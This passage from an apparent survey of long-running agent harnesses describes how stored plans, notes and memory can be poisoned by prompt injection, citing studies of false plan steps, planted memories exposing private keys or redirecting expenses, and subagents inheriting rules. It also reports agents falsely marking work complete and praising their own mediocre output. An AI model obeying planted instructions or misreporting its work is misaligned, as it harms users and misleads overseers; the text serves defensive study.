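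Later sessions may change only the "passes" field. The agent can write freely in the progress file beside the list, so it can record discoveries without changing the requirements. In *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, panqiwei explains that the list is in JSON because models are less likely to make casual edits to structured data than to ordinary text. The restriction to the "passes" field seems to depend on the model following instructions. Mejba notes that the initializer and the coding agent have the same system prompt and tools and differ only in their first prompt, so the coding agent presumably could rewrite a description.

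An agent that changes only a feature's status can still set it incorrectly. Anthropic found that agents often marked features as complete without trying them the way a user would. A test of one piece of code might pass even though a button on the page does nothing.

Accounts differ on how much of the list came from the user. ZenML says the initializer expanded a high-level prompt, while Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the earlier harness had required a detailed specification from the user. With a detailed specification, the model would mainly have divided the user's requirements into testable pieces, whereas with a one-sentence prompt it would have had to invent most of the 200 features.

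### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

In the 2026 design, a planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification and is meant to invent details the user didn't give. A generator then builds the product, and an evaluator tests it. Anthropic told the planner to be ambitious about scope and to look for ways to add AI features.

In one test, the request was for a 2D game maker with features including a level editor, a sprite editor, behaviours for game objects and a playable test mode. The planner produced a specification with 16 features in ten stages. These features included sound effects, music, an AI level designer and a way to share games by link, none of which the request mentioned. Some users might welcome the additions, but one who wanted a small program for a child would have had to object after the specification was written.

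Anthropic wanted the planner to leave out detailed technical decisions because it feared that a mistake in them would spread through everything built afterwards. A mistake about what the user wants could spread in the same way. Before coding began on each stage, the generator and evaluator negotiated a contract defining what would count as finished. The contract for the third stage had 27 criteria. The evaluator checked the program against the contract and the specification, so if the specification left out one of the user's conditions, the evaluator could pass a program that didn't meet it.

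Anthropic found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, and having a different agent judge the work addressed this problem. The evaluator was also lenient at first. It would find a real fault and then decide it didn't matter. Several rounds of changes to its prompt made it stricter, which Anthropic found much easier than making a generator critical of its own work.

The full harness cost over 20 times as much as a single agent and produced a game maker in which the game could be played. In the single agent's version, the characters didn't respond to the controls. This comparison covers only one pair of runs and measures how well the program worked, so it gives little evidence about whether the longer specification kept the generator closer to the request.

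Anthropic later removed the stages because Opus 4.6 could build the product without them, and had the evaluator test it after the build instead of at each stage. It kept the planner because the generator otherwise started building without a specification and produced fewer features. Having fewer features may well be a failure when the request is for "a fully featured" music program, as in Anthropic's next test, but not when the bookshop owner wants only a price update.

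The wording of the evaluator's criteria also affected the results in unexpected ways. In earlier work on web design, Anthropic's criteria included a phrase comparing the best designs to museum pieces, and the designs began to look alike. A phrase in a protected document can similarly influence every later session, even if the user would not have chosen it.

### Repeating the prompt and judging the result

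A much simpler method is to give the agent the same prompt again whenever it stops. Developers call this the Ralph loop, and *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026) describes Codex goals as OpenAI's version of it. In the most basic form, a short script starts a new session each time, and the agent reads its files to see what it has already done. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani) states that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening from a script and a JSON file.

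Such a script starts every session with the user's exact words and a short context. Compaction can't remove those words between sessions because the script supplies a new copy each time. But the agent also reads the task list it left behind, which may contradict the prompt, and the script cannot detect whether the work is complete. If the prompt is an ordinary file in the project folder, the agent may be able to edit that too.

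Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, uses a separate model call as a judge after each turn. The judge receives the goal and roughly the last 4,000 characters of the agent's reply, and decides whether the agent should continue, wait, or stop because the goal is complete or impossible. If the judge fails to give a usable answer, the agent continues, up to a default limit of 20 turns. Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)* credits the idea of a lasting goal to Codex.

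The user can add a "completion contract", as Nous Research calls it, with five optional fields: the outcome, how to verify it, what must not change, which files or systems the agent may use, and when to stop and ask. The last field suits the bookshop owner's request better than a list of features. With a contract, the judge is supposed to accept only concrete evidence, but it sees only the agent's report of that evidence. If the bookshop agent's final message said that all prices were up to date and didn't mention the 14 large rises, the judge would have no way to discover them.

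Claude Code's judge receives more information. After each turn, a small, fast model is given the user's condition and the conversation so far, according to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*. It can't run commands or open files, so Anthropic advises users to choose conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate. If the condition isn't met, the agent receives the judge's short explanation as guidance for the next turn. The judge works from the user's exact condition, but its explanation adds a paraphrase near the end of the agent's context, and that paraphrase might emphasize one requirement at the expense of another.

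Hermes also lets users add commands that must succeed before it calls the judge. If a command fails, Hermes sends the output back to the agent, and by default it pauses the goal after three retries. A model can't pass these checks just by claiming that the work is done, but they cover only requirements that someone has managed to express as commands.

### Evidence that a stored request helps

OpenAI and Nous Research explain why a lasting goal should keep an agent on its task, but neither compares the same agent with and without one. Vaughan mentions a session in which Codex worked on a device driver for 14 hours and made more than 1,000 tool calls. This shows that an agent can keep working for a long time, but not that it followed all its instructions.

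The compaction experiments offer better support, though they tested other agents. Restoring a missing rule, either in the summary or in the user's next message, reduced violations. A stored goal should help in the same way if the harness restores it in time. Fan and colleagues' harness also kept the initial task word for word, but it did so in every run, so their results can't show what effect this had.

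Storing the instruction doesn't help much when the agent can see it but follows something else. In the experiments on inherited goal drift, the system prompt stated the correct goal throughout, but some models still continued the previous agent's mistakes. Having the harness repeat the objective at the end of the context might work better than stating it in a system prompt at the beginning, but those experiments didn't include that setup.

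### When a model writes the protected text

Freezing a list prevents the losses that come from rewriting it, but not those in the first version. If each condition has a 2% risk of being lost, as in the earlier invented example, and losses are independent, 18% of ten-condition lists would lack at least one condition from the start. An agent that rewrites its list with the request in view may restore a missing condition, but an agent that is allowed to change only the status can't, even if it notices the omission.

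Codex goals can have this problem even though the user is supposed to word them. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* suggests discussing the project with Codex and then asking it to set the goal, in which case the model writes the objective. Under the tool's description, the objective should be concrete but doesn't have to use the user's exact words. The model can't correct the text afterwards, so if it left out the 10% rule, the harness would return the incomplete version at every continuation until the owner noticed.

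Nous Research recommends having a model draft the completion contract. The drafting command shows the user the contract and immediately starts the first turn, so the user reviews the contract while the agent is already working from it. On messaging platforms, the user has to stop the agent before setting a new goal.

A stored goal may also only refer to another document. Codex limits objectives to 4,000 characters, and XAI Router's *Codex Goals Guide* (2026) reports that OpenAI advises putting anything longer in a file. One of OpenAI's examples is a goal to implement PLAN.md. The database then keeps the file's name unchanged, but the agent may still be able to edit the requirements in the file.

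OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* calls this kind of goal weak for another reason: it gives Codex nothing to test against. In its stronger example, Codex is told to port a software library, keep the public interface compatible and judge success by the library's original tests. Tests written before the agent started are a good standard because they don't depend on how the agent interprets the request. They also need protection from changes, and Anthropic suggests adding a condition that no other test file may be modified.

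### Vague requests and changes of mind

Copying a request exactly does not fix its flaws. Vaughan warns that an agent given a goal such as "Make this codebase better" can spend hours going through unrelated files, and repeating the goal in its context 40 times does not define "better". The usual solution is to expand the request before work begins. OpenAI suggests a planning session or an interview in which Codex asks the user questions.

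People can write the expanded version of a goal instead of leaving it to the agent. In almost every goal, Trail of Bits refers to a file called THREAT_MODEL.md, which defines what counts as a valid bug without explaining how to find one. It recommends that every open-source project write such a file, so that the people responsible for the project can set the standard while the agent chooses its methods. If a model writes the expanded version, the harness can keep the original request beside it and give the request priority when the two conflict.

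Users learn things during a job and change their minds, so a harness that protects the original instruction still has to let them revise it. When a user edits a goal in Codex, Codex replaces the old wording and sends the model a hidden instruction to avoid work that served only the old objective. Hermes lets the user add numbered criteria while keeping the original goal, and the judge has to consider all of them.

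Ordinary follow-up messages are a less safe way to change a constraint. OpenAI says users can send them during a run for this purpose, but a message doesn't edit the stored objective. Suppose the bookshop owner decides halfway through that the agent should ask about any rise over 5%. If the owner only sends a message, the next continuation still repeats the 10% rule, now closer to the end of the context than the correction. The agent may work out which rule is newer, especially since Codex tries to keep recent user messages through compaction, but editing the goal removes the doubt. Adding a criterion in Hermes would leave both thresholds in force. That is harmless here because 5% is stricter, but it would be a problem if the owner had raised the threshold to 20%.

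### Four records for the bookshop

These designs could be combined so that the request, the standard for completion and the agent's working notes have different owners. For the bookshop, the records might look like this after the agent has read the supplier's file:

| Record | Contents | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | "Update our catalogue to the supplier's new prices. If a price goes up by more than 10%, ask me before you change it." | Only the owner |
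| Acceptance list | 1. Every title in the supplier's file has a match in the catalogue. 2. Every catalogue price equals the supplier's price. 3. The website shows the new prices. | The agent drafts it and the owner approves it. After that, the agent may change only the status of an item. |
| Plan | Convert the book numbers, match the titles, update the prices, check the website. | The agent, at any time |
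| Notes | 1,140 titles matched. The other 60 have book numbers in a new format. | The agent, at any time |

Items 2 and 3 of the acceptance list cover the first sentence of the request, but no item covers the second. Checking the finished work against the list won't reveal this omission, because all three items will be true after the agent changes every price, including the 14 that rise by more than 10%. To find it, someone has to go through the request and look for an item that covers each sentence.

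The list then needs a fourth item: the owner approved every rise of more than 10% before the agent made it. Item 2 must also change, because the owner may refuse some rises, and those prices will then differ from the supplier's. Leaving it unchanged would push the agent towards breaking the rule to complete its list.

A quick check of this kind could still miss a weakened condition, such as "Report rises over 10%". Printing the sentence from the request next to the item would make it easier to see that "report" has replaced "ask me before". A separate model could compare the two in a new conversation, where it would see only those short texts and have no earlier work of its own to bias it. Sun and colleagues' handover experiment gives some reason for optimism. When they prompted the acting agent to check whether it had authorization, it almost never took a forbidden action, even though the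 note was still wrong.

The comparison has to happen before the agent changes any prices. A completion check like the one in Codex might reveal that nobody had asked the owner, and the agent could then restore the old prices, but customers might already have seen the new ones. For a condition like this, the harness could also block any price rise above 10% until the owner approves it. Someone still has to turn the owner's sentence into that rule and decide whether the 10% applies to the price with or without tax. If a model does this, the owner needs to check the rule as carefully as the list.

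## Experiments with instructions planted in plans and notes

A harness that protects the user's request from the agent's rewording may still let in other people's text. Agents read web pages, emails and documents written by strangers, and in a prompt injection the agent wrongly treats that text as an instruction. In a single session, the danger usually ends when the text leaves the context. The danger can last much longer if the agent copies the text into its plan or notes.

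Suppose the supplier's price file tells shops to display one publisher's books first. The bookshop agent reads the file only once, but if it copies that instruction into its to-do list, it rereads it at every update, and if it saves the instruction in its notes, later sessions start with it. The copy also no longer looks like the supplier's text. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) uses the term "laundering" for cases where an agent rewrites a web page in its own words and a defence that inspects the resulting note finds nothing wrong. Models also tend to judge actions in their own turns too favourably, so they may be less critical of the copy than of the original.

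Some harnesses give these copies considerable authority. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) reports that the coding agents Cline and Gemini CLI let the model write lasting instructions for itself, which the harness loads into the system prompt of future sessions.

### False steps in a web agent's plan

Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, tested what an agent does when someone else has changed its plan. They mainly studied Agent-E, in which a planner divides the user's request into steps and a second component operates the browser. After every step, the planner compares progress with the plan. They ran the planner on GPT-4o, inserted a false step into the plan without changing the user's request, and counted how often the agent did what the attacker wanted.

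The first benchmark had 15 tasks in each of four categories, and the agent attempted each task five times. The false steps told the agent to give a wrong fact, express a particular opinion, advertise a product or send private data to an outside site. False steps unrelated to the request never worked for facts or private data, but they worked in 70.7% of runs for opinions. Related ones worked in 18.7% of runs for facts, 94.7% for opinions, 78.7% for advertisements and 35.6% for private data. A false step that also gave a plausible reason for disclosing the data worked in 53.3% of runs.

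The planner rejected unrelated steps, so it evidently checked the plan against the request to some extent. It had less basis for rejecting a step when the request allowed several answers. For example, if a user asks for the most influential technology product, a plan that names Google Glass doesn't contradict the request.

The second benchmark compared corrupted plans with ordinary prompt injection. It used 45 web tasks, and in each one the attacker tried to get the user's name, date of birth and address. Without defences, both kinds of attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. The researchers then marked web content as data and added safety instructions to the system prompt. These defences made prompt injection much less successful against Agent-E, even when the attacker repeated the injected text every time the agent retrieved a page. A single false step in the plan still worked in 46%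 of cases. Browser-use, an agent with no separate planner, was more vulnerable, and false entries in its memory worked in up to 63% of cases.

These defences covered web pages but not the plan, so the comparison shows that they don't protect stored text. It doesn't show that an attacker's words are more persuasive in a plan than on a page.

The experiment also makes a strong assumption, that the attacker can write to someone else's stored plan. Patlan and colleagues suggest that an attacker might get this access through unprotected storage on the user's device, an outside cloud service or a compromised browser extension. They describe their attacker as restricted because it can't alter the request, the web pages or the agent's code. Agent-E's plan also lasts for only one session, so the attacker would have little time to change it.

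### False memories and a repeated request

Other attacks don't need access to the agent's storage because the agent saves the planted text itself. In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents whose memory system automatically extracts user preferences from what they read. Emails, code comments and product descriptions contained false preferences. When the agent later received a risky request, the memory system supplied these preferences as apparent evidence that the user was comfortable with it. In one example, an agent publicly posted every line of a file, including a social security number.

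The benchmark also includes attacks that gradually shift the agent's objective, for example from low prices to premium brands, and attacks that add an unwanted task to the user's own. As a defence against all three, the researchers repeated the user's prompt at every round. Each cell shows the attack's success rate in percent without the repetition and then with it:

| Model | Shifted objective | Added task | False memory |
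|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 92.2 → 69.0 | 93.1 → 95.1 | 48.0 → 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1 | 67.4 → 37.9 | 86.8 → 68.1 | 34.6 → 24.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 → 51.7 | 79.9 → 66.7 | 63.3 → 56.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.7 → 31.0 | 21.5 → 20.8 | 51.3 → 27.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8 → 10.3 | 43.1 → 31.9 | 67.3 → 43.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 38.8 → 8.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 never carried out an added task, but attacks using false memories succeeded against it in more than a third of cases. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were also more vulnerable to false memories, while the other three models were more vulnerable to added tasks. The attacks used different tasks, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But a model that has learned to ignore instructions in an email may still act on a preference that seems to come from its user.

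Repeating the prompt reduced the attacks' success rate in 16 of the 18 cells. The harness repeated the user's own words instead of the agent's restatement. This makes the result useful evidence on recitation, because the ablations of to-do lists lack that comparison. The attacks lasted at most 15 turns, so the request was probably not far back in the context, and the repetition may have helped by making the request more prominent.

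The results for shifted objectives and false memories are harder to interpret. The shopping agent's instruction to save money was in its system prompt, so the repeated user prompt may not have included it. In the false-memory attacks, the user's request was itself risky, and repeating it added no warning. Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that the defence is unreliable is fair, since more than half of the attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded in every column.

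### Rules that outlast their source

In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) followed planted rules across sessions in Claude Code and OpenClaw, a personal agent. In one case, an imported note told the agent to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. The researchers removed the note, started a new session and asked for a routine summary. The expense record still named the right company.

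Each agent ran on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The four combinations stored the complete rule in 75 to 92% of the attempts that used outside documents. They followed a stored rule in the later session 59 to 76% of the time. Across both stages, 49 to 63% of all attempts changed a later decision. Most of these runs would have looked normal to the user, because the agent finished the task and did nothing else unusual.

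Storage rates were high partly because the user asked the agent to adopt the document's workflow rules. If the agent didn't store the rule at first, the researchers allowed one follow-up. The rates therefore apply to cases where the user has unknowingly approved the planted rule, and provide little evidence of how often an agent would adopt such a rule unprompted.

After four unrelated sessions, the share of attempts in which Claude Code followed the stored rule had fallen by only five percentage points with either model. In a separate test with the newer Claude Haiku 5.5, the planted text was in an image on a shopping page. Claude Code later favoured the attacker's product in 40% of cases, compared with 2.5% after a clean image.

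In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) found it much harder to get outside text into an agent's files. They set up a test workspace with instructions for the agent to save anything that might be useful later, without asking first, but initial attempts to make Claude Code or Codex overwrite their trusted files with outside content rarely worked. The researchers therefore put the text in the files themselves. Such text might otherwise get there when a user copies a configuration from a public forum.

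They used three planted rules, each in a different file. The first told the agent to add code that exposed the user's private key, the second to install an outdated package with known security flaws, and the third to recommend a particular credit card. The agent worked on a relevant task, then an unrelated one, then another relevant one. Each cell shows in how many of ten trials the agent followed the rule in the first and last sessions, and, in brackets, in how many the rule was still in its files at the end:

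| Model | Private key | Outdated package | Credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 → 10 (10) | 8 → 1 (10) | 1 → 0 (6) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 → 0 (10) | 7 → 9 (10) | 0 → 0 (9) |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 → 0 (0) | 0 → 0 (10) | 4 → 2 (5) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 → 0 (2) | 8 → 1 (10) | 10 → 9 (10) |

Opus 4.7 never exposed the key, but it left the rule in place every time. When it recognized the credit card rule as an injection, it suggested that the user delete the lines. Leaving the deletion to the user is sensible for an agent that shouldn't edit its user's files without permission, but a weaker model might follow the rule in the next session.

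GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but it moved the instruction to do so into AGENTS.md, which made the instruction more prominent and gave it more authority than the attacker had. Codex loads that file automatically at the start of every session.

### Subagents that inherit a rule

A main agent can also pass planted text to the subagents it creates. Cai, Zhang and Hei demonstrated this in *When Child Inherits* (2026) with OpenClaw, which gave some subagents a copy of the main agent's full context. They told the main agent to read out a file whenever a user said "popcorn", then had it create a subagent to tell jokes about history. When they said "popcorn" to the subagent, it read out the file.

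The researchers reproduced this and three related flaws with MiniMax M2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which shows that the flaws don't depend on one model. They give no success rates, so the result doesn't show which model is safest. The rule was a direct instruction to the main agent, so an attacker would first have to get a rule into that agent's context.

Whether a planted rule spreads to subagents depends heavily on the harness. Two other systems, Hermes and Agent Zero, start each subagent with a prompt written for its role, so the rule spreads only if that prompt includes it.

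Copying the context also causes problems when nobody is attacking. A subagent keeps the version it received, so it would miss any later change to the bookshop owner's 10% rule. Deleting a planted rule from the main agent's memory also wouldn't remove it from subagents already running.

### Disclosed cases and fixes

Habler and Chang, security researchers at Cisco, demonstrated a way to plant instructions in Claude Code's memory and reported it to Anthropic. According to Gadgil and colleagues, a malicious software package changed the agent's global memory files, and the effect persisted across projects, sessions and restarts. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Habler warns that one such memory could also reach other users and subagents.

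Anthropic removed user memories from Claude Code's system prompt in version 2.1.50. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a Cisco researcher calls this the right fix. The change gives planted text less authority but doesn't stop a program from changing the memory files. Anthropic told Cisco that it deliberately lets programs running under the user's account edit memories, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install.

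Attackers have used a similar method outside the laboratory. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security company Snyk on malicious agent add-ons that planted text in memory files so that it would persist. The add-ons were distributed through the online registry ClawHub.

### Making the plan before reading anything

One defence is to derive the plan from the user's request alone. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a design in which a trusted planner decides which tool calls the task needs before the agent reads any outside content. A separate monitor allows only those calls. A malicious web page can't add a step because the plan is already fixed.

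This protection reduces what the agent can do. The bookshop agent, for example, couldn't have planned its script for converting book numbers before it opened the supplier's file. Cai and colleagues report that CaMeL, a leading system of this kind, achieves provable security on 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test. *ROPE* (2026) notes that defences that hold an agent to a predicted plan also penalize harmless departures from it.

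Some tasks require the agent to act on what a document says. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of reading an email and adding a meeting to the calendar if the email requests one. The usual solution is to ask the user to approve the action, but users who receive many such requests may start approving them without looking, and an attacker can try to mislead the user too. A fixed plan also can't prevent false information in a document from ending up in the agent's summary.

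*ROPE* handles part of this problem by deciding separately for each sensitive value whether the user's request permits an outside source. The bookshop owner asked for the supplier's prices, so the agent could take prices from the supplier's file, but not an email address to send the sales records to. *ROPE* would still allow prices that someone had tampered with, because they come from the file the owner chose. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) identifies poisoned trusted sources as a general weakness of defences that rely on where text came from.

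### Recording where each item came from

A harness can label every stored item with its source and give less authority to items from outside. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), this reduced the success rate of planted entries from about 80% to zero on small models with two to fifteen such entries in memory. The rate rose to as much as 30% when attackers could forge the label to make an entry look like the agent's own.

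In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a filter that caught 83% of prompt injections rejected none of 360 memories containing false statements, presumably because a false statement can look just like a true one. Ranking memories partly by source was statistically indistinguishable from having no defence. A small penalty for outside sources had too little effect, while a larger one kept even correct outside memories from ever outranking similar trusted ones, though an agent that must learn from documents needs some outside memories.

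Labels also have to remain correct when the agent rewrites the text. If the agent combines the owner's request and the supplier's file into one to-do item, the harness has to give that item a single label. Labeling it as outside text would weaken the owner's instruction, while labeling it as the owner's would give the supplier's text the owner's authority. Keeping the two in separate records avoids this problem.

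These defences seem to have little downside when nobody is attacking. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four of them on harmless conversations. Token use rose by 4.5% with all four switched on, and none had a detectable effect on accuracy, although the uncertainty of 2.4 to 4.6 points could hide a small loss. Source checking added no tokens, but it also never blocked anything, so the test doesn't show what overhead it would add when it did. Another defence, which filtered memories as the agent retrieved them, withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions.

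### Limiting who can write to the plan

Codex goals already prevent the model from replacing the user's objective, and a harness could protect notes in a similar way. Gadgil and colleagues recommend that a person review any change to files that guide the agent's behaviour across sessions. They also suggest letting less trusted files supply facts but not override general rules. Cai and colleagues propose a registry that fixes each subagent's permissions when it starts. Neither team measured how well its proposal protects the agent or how much it slows the work.

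An agent that can't update its notes loses much of their benefit, so in practice someone has to approve the updates. In *MemHarmBench*, the user had effectively approved them by asking the agent to adopt the document's rules. A review helps only if the user reads the rule itself and notices what it changes, such as where a payment goes. Limits on the agent also don't stop other software from editing the same files.

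### Checking the plan before risky actions

A harness can also compare the plan with the original instruction before the agent sends data, spends money or deletes anything. Agent-E's planner made this kind of comparison and rejected the most obvious false steps. Jiang and colleagues repeated the user's prompt, which makes the comparison easier but doesn't ensure that it happens.

A harness can find planted text by checking whether the user requested each item in the plan. This check would catch an instruction to send the bookshop's sales records to a stranger, but it would pass "Flag rises over 10%", which comes from the owner's request. To find honest omissions, the harness also needs to check whether the plan covers each condition in the request. A system built only for security may well leave out this second check.

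The first check can also reject legitimate work. The owner never mentioned converting book numbers, so a strict comparison would treat that step as suspicious. Similarly, *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that defences can make an agent suppress instruction-like text that it needs as data for its task. For example, a summary of a colleague's email should include the colleague's requests, even though the agent shouldn't act on them.

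### A planted error and an honest one

The experiments on goal drift mostly gave agents a misleading history. Patlan and colleagues instead added a false step to the agent's plan and kept the user's request in the context, which is closer to the situation that matters for entrenchment. The agent often followed the false step, so a plan can lead an agent away from a request it can still read.

It is harder to say how often an ordinary mistake would have the same effect. The attackers chose text that the agent was likely to follow, so their success rates are too high to use as an estimate for ordinary errors. But most of their false steps added something the user hadn't asked for, or filled in something the request had left open. An agent's own mistakes often remove or weaken a condition, as when "ask me" became "flag". Such a line still resembles the request, so the agent has less reason to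 question it than a sudden instruction to disclose an address. Even with no attacker involved, Gemini spent hours looking for an item that didn't exist.

Haiku 4.5's results suggest that an agent's own output can strengthen a wrong instruction. Across several combinations of the private key test, Haiku followed the planted rule in 28 of 40 first sessions. After working on the same project once under that rule, it followed the rule in all ten final sessions. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the rise to the code Haiku had already written, which made the rule look like normal practice. Ten trials is a small sample, and the earlier code wasn't the only influence, because the planted rule was still in the file. Deleting the rule but keeping the code would show whether the code alone was enough to sustain the error.
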